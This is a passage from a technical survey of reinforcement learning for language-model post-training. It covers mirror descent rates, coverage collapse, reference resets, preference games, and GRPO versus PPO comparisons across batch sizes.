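For sequential problems, Lan and Xiao proved that under exact mirror descent with a constant step size, the gap to the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of outer iterations. Xiao also proved a linear rate for step sizes that grow geometrically. Li and Wei credit Johnson and colleagues (2023) with another linear rate, in which the step size adapts to the current policy and the gap shrinks by a factor of γ, the discount on later rewards, at each iteration.

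For whole answers, these linear rates are less significant than they seem. Exact steps add, so the result depends only on the sum of the step sizes. Doubling the step size at every iteration roughly doubles that sum and halves the bound on the gap. A whole answer also has no later rewards to discount, so γ is effectively zero and one large enough step is sufficient.

With a penalty towards a fixed reference policy, the method also converges linearly, but to a different policy. In the earlier example with both penalties (η = 1 and β = 0.25), the distance between the log-odds of success and their limit is multiplied by 1/(1 + ηβ) = 0.8 at each step.

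Most of this theory concerns the reward. If several actions are equally good, the reward could converge while the policy keeps moving probability between them. In July 2026, Li and Wei showed that, for a wide class of mirror maps, the policy always converges to a single optimal policy, given exact action values and any constant step size. The mirror map determines how it gets there. In the table, Δ is the difference in value between the best and the next-best action.

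| Mirror map | How the reward gap closes in the end |
|---|---|
| Squared norm | Reaches zero after finitely many iterations |
| Negative entropy | Shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ηΔ) per iteration |
| Tsallis entropy with q = ½ | Shrinks as 1/k² |
| Hellinger map, −Σ √(1 − π²) | Shrinks as 1/k², or reaches zero if every state has several best actions |

The difference comes from the dual coordinate of a zero probability. With negative entropy it is minus infinity, so bad actions never quite disappear, whereas with the squared norm it is zero, so they can. For example, if a policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer and starts with a 10% probability of the right one, two steps of size 1 with the squared norm raise that probability to 60% and then to exactly 100%.

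For whole answers and the KL divergence, the closed-form update gives the limit, which is the base model restricted to the best answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

### Coverage and the exact rate

A trainer wants to know how the cost of training depends on the quality of the base model. Huang and colleagues measure that quality by coverage:

C(π) = average over prompts of 1/π(best answers | x)

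For a single prompt, coverage is the expected number of samples needed to see one optimal answer. Hard prompts dominate the average across prompts. If a model solves half its prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its coverage is 51, although its average success rate is 25.5%.

Coverage also matters for the simplest alternative to training, which is to sample N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of them is optimal is at most C_base/N, where C_base is the base model's coverage. Huang and colleagues ask whether training can be similarly efficient. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if it gets within ε of the best possible reward and the numbers of samples and gradient steps it uses are at most polynomial in C_base, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class.

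Exact mirror descent easily passes this test as far as outer iterations are concerned. Let p_t be the probability of an optimal answer to a given prompt after t steps, J_t the expected reward and r* the highest possible reward. The exact step multiplies the probability of every optimal answer by exp(ηr*)/Z_t, and log Z_t equals ηb*, so

log p_{t+1} − log p_t = η(r* − b*)

As the regression section showed, b* is the best value of the penalised reward. It therefore equals the new expected reward minus a KL penalty, and cannot exceed J_{t+1}. This gives

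η(r* − J_{t+1}) ≤ log p_{t+1} − log p_t

Adding these inequalities over t steps cancels everything on the right except log p_t − log p_0, which is at most log(1/p_0). Exact steps never lower the expected reward, so the latest shortfall is no larger than the average one. Dividing by ηt and averaging over prompts gives

shortfall after t steps ≤ log(C_base)/(ηt)

The last step uses the fact that an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average.

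With a 10% success rate and η = 1, the bound after five steps is 0.46, while the true shortfall is about 0.06. The bound is loose here because it also covers rewards that are close together. If wrong answers earned 0.6 instead of 0, the shortfall after five steps would be 0.22.

The bound depends very weakly on coverage, tripling when C_base rises from 10 to 1,000. But it holds only if the policy takes each step exactly, and ordinary gradient ascent can behave quite differently.

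### How plain policy gradient loses coverage

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which REINFORCE converges extremely slowly, even though the base model is good. There is one prompt, and each answer has its own score in a softmax. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, so C_base is 6. Another answer has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over at least 1/ε answers with a reward of 0. The gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise.

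The gradient for each answer's score is its probability times its advantage. For ε = 0.001, the expected reward starts at about 0.5, so the best answer and its rival have almost the same advantage, but the rival is twice as probable. Its score therefore rises twice as fast (by 0.166 times the learning rate, compared with 0.083), and faster as its lead grows. The softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so the best answer eventually loses probability even though its score keeps rising. The expected reward still increases at every step, because the worthless answers lose probability.

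Once the rival has nearly all the probability, the expected reward is about 0.997. The best answer's advantage is only about 0.003, and the gradient multiplies that advantage by the answer's probability, which is now tiny. Training stalls until the best answer slowly regains probability. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent it. To come within ε of the best reward, the policy must give the best answer a probability of at least 2/3, making it at least twice as likely as the rival. It started half as likely, so the ratio must grow at least fourfold. The optimum under the penalty multiplies that ratio by e^(3εη), so η must be at least log 4/(3ε), or 462 for ε = 0.001. With η = 462, the penalty gives an answer whose probability has fallen a thousandfold a bonus of only 0.015.

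The theorem bounds the number of steps that REINFORCE needs to get within ε of the best reward and stay there. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2, the largest that the theorem allows.

| ε | Rival's reward | Coverage rises from 6 to at least | Steps with the KL penalty, at least | Steps without it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | (no rise guaranteed) | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
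| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10 billion | 57 billion | 10²⁷⁰ |

The number of steps grows as exp(1/(4√ε)) with the penalty and as exp(1/(16ε)) without it. The penalty therefore greatly reduces the number of steps when ε is small, but the growth is still exponential. In the table, the guaranteed collapse becomes severe only when the rival's reward is within a fraction of a percent of the best.

Rewards of 0 or 1 rule out this construction. On a single prompt with such rewards, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so coverage can't get worse while the reward rises. The collapse needs partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes or the score from a learned reward model. When many prompts share weights, gains on easy prompts could also hide losses on hard ones, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

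### Resetting the reference policy

The exact mirror descent step avoids the collapse because it multiplies the ratio of the best answer's probability to its rival's by e^(3εη), no matter how rare the best answer is. With η = 1 and ε = 0.001, the ratio grows by only 0.3% per step but quadruples after 462 steps. A strong penalty with a fixed reference policy would have stopped this growth after the first 0.3%.

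Huang and colleagues turn this into a general method called Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Between resets, an inner loop of gradient steps only has to get close to the exact target. A strong penalty keeps that target nearby, where gradient ascent works well, and the resets let the small improvements accumulate.

The approximation has to be good, because errors carry over from one iteration to the next. In the proof, the square root of each iteration's KL divergence from its target adds to a running total. To keep that total small over T iterations, each divergence has to be of order 1/T². The exact condition is

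KL(π_{t+1}‖target) ≤ 1/(64 C_base T² log(eT))

If this condition holds at every iteration, the final shortfall is at most log(2C_base)/(ηT), which is nearly the same bound as for exact steps. For most prompts, the model also keeps at least half of the base model's probability of an optimal answer throughout training.

These conditions are strict, and the second guarantee is rather weak. For C_base = 10, η = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.1, the method needs 30 outer iterations, and each must end within a KL divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁷ of its target. The coverage guarantee then applies to only 76% of prompts. Still, the result improves on the convergence theorem of Xiong and colleagues, in which the error floor depends on how well the later policies cover the optimal one. Here only the base model's coverage matters, and one can estimate that before training.

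Huang and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem with 102 possible answers, using exact gradients. The best answer had a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/16, the second-best had a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3, and the other 100 had no reward. They gave REINFORCE the strongest KL penalty that still let it come comfortably within 0.01 of the best reward.

| Method | Gradient steps to an expected reward of 0.99 |
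|---|---|
| REINFORCE, fixed reference | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 520 |

They also tried resetting after 1, 5 and 50 steps, and 10 was the fastest. With 100 steps per reset, the policy reached the target after about 29 resets, close to the 30 needed when each inner problem is solved exactly. With 10 steps it needed 52 resets, but each took a tenth as many steps. Solving each inner problem roughly therefore worked best here, although the theorem requires a very accurate solution. Resetting after every step reduces the method to plain policy gradient.

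### Gradient steps and samples

To count gradient steps, Huang and colleagues assume that the policy is log-linear with d features and that the reward is linear in the same features, with size at most B. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Step size η | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping or a critic | 1/B | C_base B³/ε³ | d C_base B³/ε³ |
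| REBEL, pairs from the latest policy | log(2C_base)/(2B) | C_base B³/ε³ | C_base B³/ε³ |
| Kimi loss, mean reward | √ε/(C_base^¼ B^1.5) | C_base^1.25 B^3.5/ε^3.5 | d C_base^1.25 B^3.5/ε^3.5 |
| Kimi loss, estimated b* | About 1/B | Order ε⁻³ | Order ε⁻⁴ |

The ε⁻³ for PPO is the number of outer iterations, which grows as 1/ε, multiplied by the number of steps in each inner loop, which grows as 1/ε². The inner loop needs that many steps because the permitted KL error shrinks as ε², and gradient ascent takes a number of steps inversely proportional to that error.

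The Kimi loss with the mean reward converges more slowly because of its bias. The bias causes an error of order η⁴, but the proof allows only about ε², so the step size η must shrink with √ε, which means more resets. Estimating b* from the group allows a larger step size but takes about 1/ε answers per prompt. Compared with the mean reward, this reduces the number of gradient steps by a factor of 1/√ε and increases the number of samples by the same factor. Halving ε multiplies the bound on gradient steps by 11 with the mean reward and by 8 with the estimate, and multiplies the bound on samples by 11 and 16 respectively.

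REBEL needs no baseline, so it avoids both problems. The number of samples it needs also grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Under the linear assumption, the exact target fits every sampled pair perfectly, so the sampling noise disappears at the solution.

For ε = 0.1, C_base = 10 and B = 1, the formula for the Kimi loss gives a step size of about 0.18, ignoring constants. Xu and colleagues used values of at least 10, so the guarantee doesn't cover their runs.

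Ignoring constants, the ε⁻³ bound for PPO falls below the lower bound for REINFORCE with the KL penalty only when ε is below about 0.00008, so the contrast is also less dramatic than "polynomial against exponential" suggests. Both are worst-case bounds, so neither predicts the length of a real training run.

### What clipping adds

In the linear setting, the KL penalty already bounds the importance ratios. At η = 1/B, no answer becomes more than e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as it is under the reference policy. This bound is a constant in the proof, and clipping would not improve the guarantee.

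With a neural network there is no such guarantee, and a few very large ratios could ruin the gradient estimate. Huang and colleagues therefore analyse a second version of PPO, which clips the ratio for the whole answer and keeps the KL penalty. The number of samples needed then depends on the clipping limits, however large the ratios become. It is again of order C_base/ε³, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of policies in the class.

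They use the narrowest limits that never clip the mirror descent target, e^(−2ηR) and e^(2ηR), for rewards between −R and R. With η = 1/R, these are 0.14 and 7.4. A stronger penalty brings the target closer and allows tighter clipping, so it makes sense to tune the two together. (PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 apply to single tokens, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

This result bounds the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps. It assumes that the optimiser comes close to the maximum of the clipped objective, which has kinks at the clipping limits. It is still unknown whether clipping can preserve coverage without a KL penalty.

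### How far the premises reach

The rule that small KL errors preserve coverage holds for any sequence of policies, including neural networks. The counts of gradient steps depend on much stronger assumptions. Huang and colleagues prove that the mirror descent target stays within the log-linear class only if the reward is linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt. To meet this condition, the frozen features of the base model would have to separate a correct proof from one with a sign error, even though the two may differ by a single token. Real training changes the features, which might help or hurt.

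Coverage can also be a poor summary of a real dataset. If, on 1% of the prompts, the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, C_base is at least 10,000, however easy the other prompts are. An extension of the theorem reduces this problem by comparing the trained policy with any chosen policy instead of the optimal one. The chosen policy could match the base model on the hardest prompts.

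The algorithms are also simplified: they take plain gradient steps on the full batch, use raw rewards instead of GRPO's normalised advantages, and treat each answer as a single action. Huang and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch with a weak KL penalty or none, and suggest a stronger penalty with more steps between resets. They didn't train a language model, so this advice still needs testing at scale.

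### Resets in a language model

The nearest practical evidence comes from NVIDIA's ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") project, which reset the reference policy during long training runs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), without these resets training stalled after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty towards the fixed reference came to dominate the objective.

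In *Scaling Up RL*, a separate report from the same group, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such a run in detail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit and replacement of unanimous groups, plus a KL penalty weighted at 0.0001. When they extended the first stage of training, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They then made a recent policy the new reference, cleared the optimiser's stored statistics and continued training, and the scores improved again. Over eight stages, they repeated this reset whenever validation scores fell or stopped rising.

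The final model beat the starting model by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the correct format, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

The run in *Scaling Up RL* shows that training can continue productively for a long time with resets, but not that resetting the reference was the cause. Every reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and some stages added new data, changed the reward or doubled the number of answers per prompt. The paper has no run that resets only the reference or only the optimiser.

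It also differs from the method in the theory, which combines a strong penalty with frequent resets. A weight of 0.0001 corresponds to η = 10,000, and the resets were rare. Such a weak penalty may still dominate because the formula used to estimate it includes the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives 0.5, that token adds about 5,000 to the estimate, or 0.5 after weighting. Resetting the reference removes such spikes, whether or not it also improves coverage.

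### Preference games

All the rates so far assume that each answer has a fixed reward, but human preferences don't always fit that assumption. In a group, a majority may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. A preference model can represent it by predicting, for any two answers, the probability that people prefer one to the other.

Training then becomes a game between two policies, each trying to write the preferred answer. The goal is a Nash policy, which wins at least half the time against every opponent. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this. For a policy π it is

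max over π₁ of win rate(π₁ against π) − min over π₂ of win rate(π against π₂)

Because the game is symmetric, the gap equals twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 50%. A gap of 0.1 means that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. In rock, paper, scissors, if a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always plays paper wins 62.5% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), so the policy's gap is 0.25. The gap measures how easily an opponent can beat the policy according to the preference model, not how good the policy's answers are in absolute terms.

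Mirror descent can use self-play, with the reward r_t(y) set to the probability that answer y beats an answer from the current policy. This reward changes whenever the policy does, so exact steps no longer simply add, and the policy can cycle, as from rock to paper to scissors. The average of the policies over T iterations still converges, with a gap of at most 4√(D/T), where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) built an earlier training method on this approach.

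Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, speed this up by forecasting the next reward. Their forecast is that it will equal the latest one. Apart from normalisation, the update becomes

log π_{t+1} = log π_t + η(2r_t − r_{t−1})

If an answer's win rate is rising, the policy moves further towards that answer than it would under plain mirror descent, and if the win rate is falling, it moves less far. Only errors in the forecast of the win rates add to the bound on the gap. These errors are small when the policy changes slowly, and another term in the proof cancels them. After T iterations, the gap is then proportional to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many iterations instead of a hundred.

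However, the constant in their theorem, which gives a bound of 4√D/T for step sizes of at most 0.5, is too small. Suppose there are two answers, and the one that always beats the other starts with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so that D = 100. Its win rate is always 0.5 higher than the other's, so its log-odds rise by at most 0.25 per iteration. After 200 iterations its probability is still only about e⁻⁵⁰ and the gap is almost 1, while the stated bound is 0.2. The usual argument for optimistic mirror descent gives a bound of 4D/T, which keeps the faster 1/T rate. With D = 100, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 then takes 4,000 iterations, compared with 160,000 for plain mirror descent. D is larger for long answers. A 500-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 makes it at least 347.

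Zhang and colleagues implement the method without a value function or a reward model. They fit differences in log probability to preferences between pairs of answers, much as REBEL fits them to rewards. They used GPT-4 to judge the results against reference answers, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval.

| Starting model | Test | Plain mirror descent | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval | 35.3% | 42.8% |
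| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 25.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | AlpacaEval | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | Arena-Hard | 37.0% | 36.4% |

The optimistic version did better in three of the four comparisons, but this is only indirect evidence for the faster rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the duality gap. They tested step sizes between 67 and 200, far above the theorem's limit of 0.5. The optimistic version also fits two policies to each batch of pairs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

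The theorem also concerns the average of all the policies, whereas the implementation keeps only the last one. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* proves that the last policy converges at a rate of 1/T if the game includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a linear rate for such a game. The penalty changes the solution, as it does with a fixed reward, so *Magnetic Preference Optimization* solves a sequence of penalised games to approach the solution of the original game.

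Later work applies the optimistic method to smaller or harder games. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and restricts the game to N answers the model has already generated. D is then at most log N, or about 4.2 for 64 answers, and the exact updates take little compute, but the method needs on the order of N² preference queries per prompt. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) allows for errors in the preference model. Its optimistic method converges at a rate of 1/T on a smoothed version of the game, but the error bound for the original game shrinks only as 1/√T, plus a constant that more iterations don't remove.

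## Comparisons with methods that learn a value function

Most of the experiments described so far compare critic-free methods with each other. Those that include PPO usually run it at a single batch size. Batch size is the number of answers (or, for an agent, complete attempts at a task) used in one policy update. Wei and colleagues, from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that it can determine which method performs better. VAPO and SAO, two critic-based methods with strong results against GRPO, had used batches of 512 and 128. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO at batch sizes from 4 to 65,536 in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

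### GRPO and PPO from small batches to large ones

In the control tasks, small networks learned to balance a pole (Pendulum) or to make a simulated runner move forward (HalfCheetah), in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions with one reward at the end. For mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 10,000 problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to carry out tasks in a computer terminal in up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result.

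Both methods maximised the same objective, with a mask that drops tokens whose importance ratio is outside the range from 0.5 to 5. They differed in how they computed the advantage and in how many answers they sampled per prompt (up to 16 for GRPO and one for PPO). The researchers also varied how much PPO relied on its critic by changing α, a setting that makes λ grow with the length of the answer. At the first token of a long answer, the actual reward has a weight of 0.00005 with α = 0.1, 0.14 with α = 0.5 and 0.51 with α = 1.5, and the remaining weight is on the critic's forecasts.

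In the table, "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led by more than two standard errors at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led from that size on and the two were tied at the largest size.

| Task | Actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
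| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads throughout |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO leads throughout | PPO leads throughout |
| Mathematics | – | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal | – | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

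With large enough batches, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic in six of seven settings. Against the two versions that relied on the critic less, GRPO won only in short control tasks. It needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer and in the harder control task.

The next table gives the language models' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

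| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
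| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The critic raised scores by 2 or 3 points in mathematics, at very small batch sizes that few developers would use, and by up to 6 points in the terminal tasks, at batch sizes normal for agents.

The mathematics results average three training runs per setting, but the terminal results come from one run each. The error bars for the terminal tasks measure only the variation between eight evaluations of the same trained model, so they probably understate the uncertainty. Both models are also small.

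Unusually, the critics could read the reference answer and a solution for mathematics problems, and the hidden tests and target state for terminal tasks. This does not bias the policy gradient, because the extra information doesn't depend on what the policy writes next. In mathematics, with α = 1.5, training with a critic that lacked this information led to a benchmark average within 0.3 points of that reached with the informed critic, although it explained only 53% of the variance in the rewards at the last token, compared with 97% for the informed critic. Wei and colleagues did not repeat this test in the terminal tasks, where the critic helped most.

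### Noise and direction

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by how closely the estimated gradient matches the true gradient in direction. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They compare direction because the gradient's length has little effect on the updates of common optimisers such as AdamW.

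Two numbers describe each method. The alignment c is the cosine between the true gradient and the method's average gradient, so it shows what would remain wrong with unlimited samples. The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Averaging over B answers divides the variance by B, so the batch gradient's mean squared length is 1 + ν/B times that of the average gradient. Its component along the true gradient stays the same on average. Dividing this component by the typical length gives

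expected cosine ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B but can't raise the cosine above c. A critic usually lowers ν because its predictions replace some of the randomness in later outcomes. If those predictions are systematically wrong, they also lower c, and more samples don't correct the error.

Setting the two methods' cosines equal and solving for B gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

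B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P)/(c_G² − c_P²)

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.6 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO has 0.9 and 1,000. Then B* = (360 − 81)/0.45 = 620.

| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If PPO relies less on its critic, its alignment and noise scale both rise. With an alignment of 0.85 and a noise scale of 300, the crossover moves to a batch size of 5,480, and GRPO's lead beyond that point is so small that it would look like a tie in an experiment.

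GRPO's alignment is exactly 1 if it subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, because its average gradient then points along the true one. Dividing by the standard deviation reweights the prompts and can lower the alignment. PPO with λ = 1 uses the critic only as a baseline, so its alignment is also essentially 1. If it also has less noise than GRPO, GRPO never overtakes it. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. This suggests that a critic can provide much of its benefit as a baseline, without its forecasts replacing any of the reward.

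The researchers tested the account on policies frozen at various points of the control training, using about two million episodes to estimate the true gradient. They measured c and ν at a batch size of 65,536, and from these the formula predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had the lower alignment, but it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic's gradient had no advantage on either measure.

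The measurements also show that GRPO's gradient noise grows with episode length, which favours a critic on long tasks. If the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, the gradient estimate is that reward times a sum of one term per action. These terms are uncorrelated, so the variance can grow in proportion to the number of actions. When episodes became 40 times longer, GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032) and 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533). If both methods' noise scales grow by the same factor, the crossover given by the formula also moves by that factor.

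The explanation is less certain for language models. Training on slightly old answers, averaging the loss over tokens and using AdamW all weaken the link between the cosine and progress. The two language-model tasks also differ in much more than length, so comparing them can't establish that length caused the later tie in the terminal tasks.

### Computing time and batch size

In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch size of 128 scored about the same as GRPO with a batch size of 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Even with all 50 hours added to this one run, PPO would use less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO.

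At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is useful only at small budgets. But PPO with α = 1.5 had already reached 38.8% at a batch size of 512, so the larger budget barely improved scores on the two test benchmarks. It helped more on 500 held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, where PPO with α = 1.5 rose from 62.3% to 69.5% and GRPO reached 70.8%.

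These comparisons depend on how much the extra samples in a larger batch help training. Li, Wang and colleagues studied this at Tencent in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (August 2026), using GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and PPO on an internal Hunyuan model. They kept the hardware fixed and applied the rule that a larger batch saves time only if the number of samples processed per hour rises by a larger factor than the number of samples needed to reach the target score.

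Larger batches can raise throughput because generating only a few answers at a time leaves much of a GPU idle. Quadrupling PPO's batch size made generation 2.29 times as fast. Whether the number of samples needed stays the same depends on the learning rate. When Li and colleagues doubled GRPO's batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, it needed 67% more samples. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the learning curves nearly coincided for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The best of these settings reached the target in 29% less time. At 2,048 prompts and above, progress per sample no longer matched that of the smaller batches.

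Batch size here means the total number of answers. Halving the number of prompts and doubling the group size barely changed the curves, which fits the small differences between group sizes that Zhou and colleagues found on MATH.

Wei and colleagues used the same policy learning rate at every batch size in their language-model runs. This makes the comparison between GRPO and PPO fair at any one batch size, but it may have worsened results at the larger sizes. With a retuned learning rate, GRPO might have needed fewer than 342 GPU-hours to match the small-batch PPO run, so the figures could overstate how much compute the critic saves.

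The Tencent measurements also complicate the noise explanation. As the batch grew from 64 to 1,024 prompts, the length of GRPO's gradient shrank almost as fast as it would if the gradient were pure noise, and between 2,048 and 4,096 it shrank more slowly. Under the formula for the batch gradient's length, both observations fit a noise scale of very roughly 30,000 to 40,000 answers. If so, a critic that reduced the noise should still improve the gradient's direction at batch sizes in the thousands. Yet in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO had caught up by 1,024. Their model was much smaller and their data were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a crossover measured on one model may not hold for another. Li and colleagues did not run GRPO and PPO on the same model, which would have tested this.

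### GLM-5.2 and single attempts

According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article about GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO, which uses a critic, for this 2026 model. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which made it difficult to average over a group.

GRPO's group mean is a baseline for answers to the same prompt, which makes it hard to apply when attempts are split into pieces. One attempt may have three pieces and another nine, and a piece from the middle of one attempt starts from a different situation than any piece of another. GRPO could still compare whole attempts and give every piece of an attempt the same advantage, but attempts with more pieces would then carry more weight, and useful pieces would get the same credit as useless ones in the same attempt. A critic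 can instead estimate the expected return from the start of any piece.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, which Z.ai used in training GLM-5.2's agent skills. The policy makes one attempt at each task, and the trainer uses that attempt as soon as it finishes. With groups of eight attempts per task, the seven faster ones would wait for the slowest while the policy kept changing, so they would be out of date when the trainer used them.

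SAO also drops every token whose importance ratio is outside fixed limits, including tokens that PPO's clipping would keep. The limits are wide, from 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and from 0.2 to 4 for programming, although Hou and colleagues call the rule strict.

Much of the method is about making the critic reliable:

- The critic trains on a large set of attempts before reinforcement learning starts.
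- It makes two updates for every update of the policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they were the main source of unstable gradients.
- The advantage calculation skips the text that tools return. It compares the forecast at the last token of one action with the forecast at the first token of the next.

Suppose the critic forecasts 0.5 at the end of a search query and 0.7 once the model has the result and starts to write again. The last token of the query then gets credit for the 0.2 rise. Hou and colleagues describe this as filtering out the randomness of the tool's reply. It removes the errors of forecasts made in the middle of the reply, but part of the randomness remains because a lucky search result still raises the next forecast.

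The SAO experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could use Python while solving mathematics problems. All methods used 128 attempts per batch. VAPO (2025) is the critic-based method that introduced the length-adaptive λ.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| Single attempts, recent mean reward as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% |
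| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| VAPO | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |

GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and VAPO after about 90. The table gives GRPO's last valid score before it collapsed. VAPO's lead over ordinary GRPO is consistent with a critic helping at this batch size, but VAPO's collapse shows that a critic doesn't make training stable.

Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from the mask. On AIME 2025, adding the mask to GRPO raised the score by 9.3 points, and replacing groups with single attempts and a critic raised it by another 3.8, about one problem out of 30. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO with the mask 27.0%. These gains are about what one would expect from Wei and colleagues' results at a batch size of 128, and are not evidence about larger batches.

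The row for single attempts without a critic is perhaps more informative. It used the average of the last eight rewards for each problem as the baseline, and the model's performance after training was about the same as before. Training with only one attempt per task seems to need a good forecast of the reward. Hou and colleagues found the same in a simulated writing task where the rewarded style changed during training. SAO recovered faster after each change than a version that used the mean of the last 128 rewards, because that mean still reflected the old preference.

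Z.ai kept SAO as part of the training software for its next model, GLM-5.3, released in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, including a rise from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0. These gains are weak evidence for a critic, since both models used SAO. The difference, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, was that Z.ai applied the recipe to more, and more varied, practice environments.

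Other developers have stayed without a critic. Moonshot kept its mean-reward loss for Kimi K2, and MiniMax still used CISPO in 2026.

### What a critic has to satisfy

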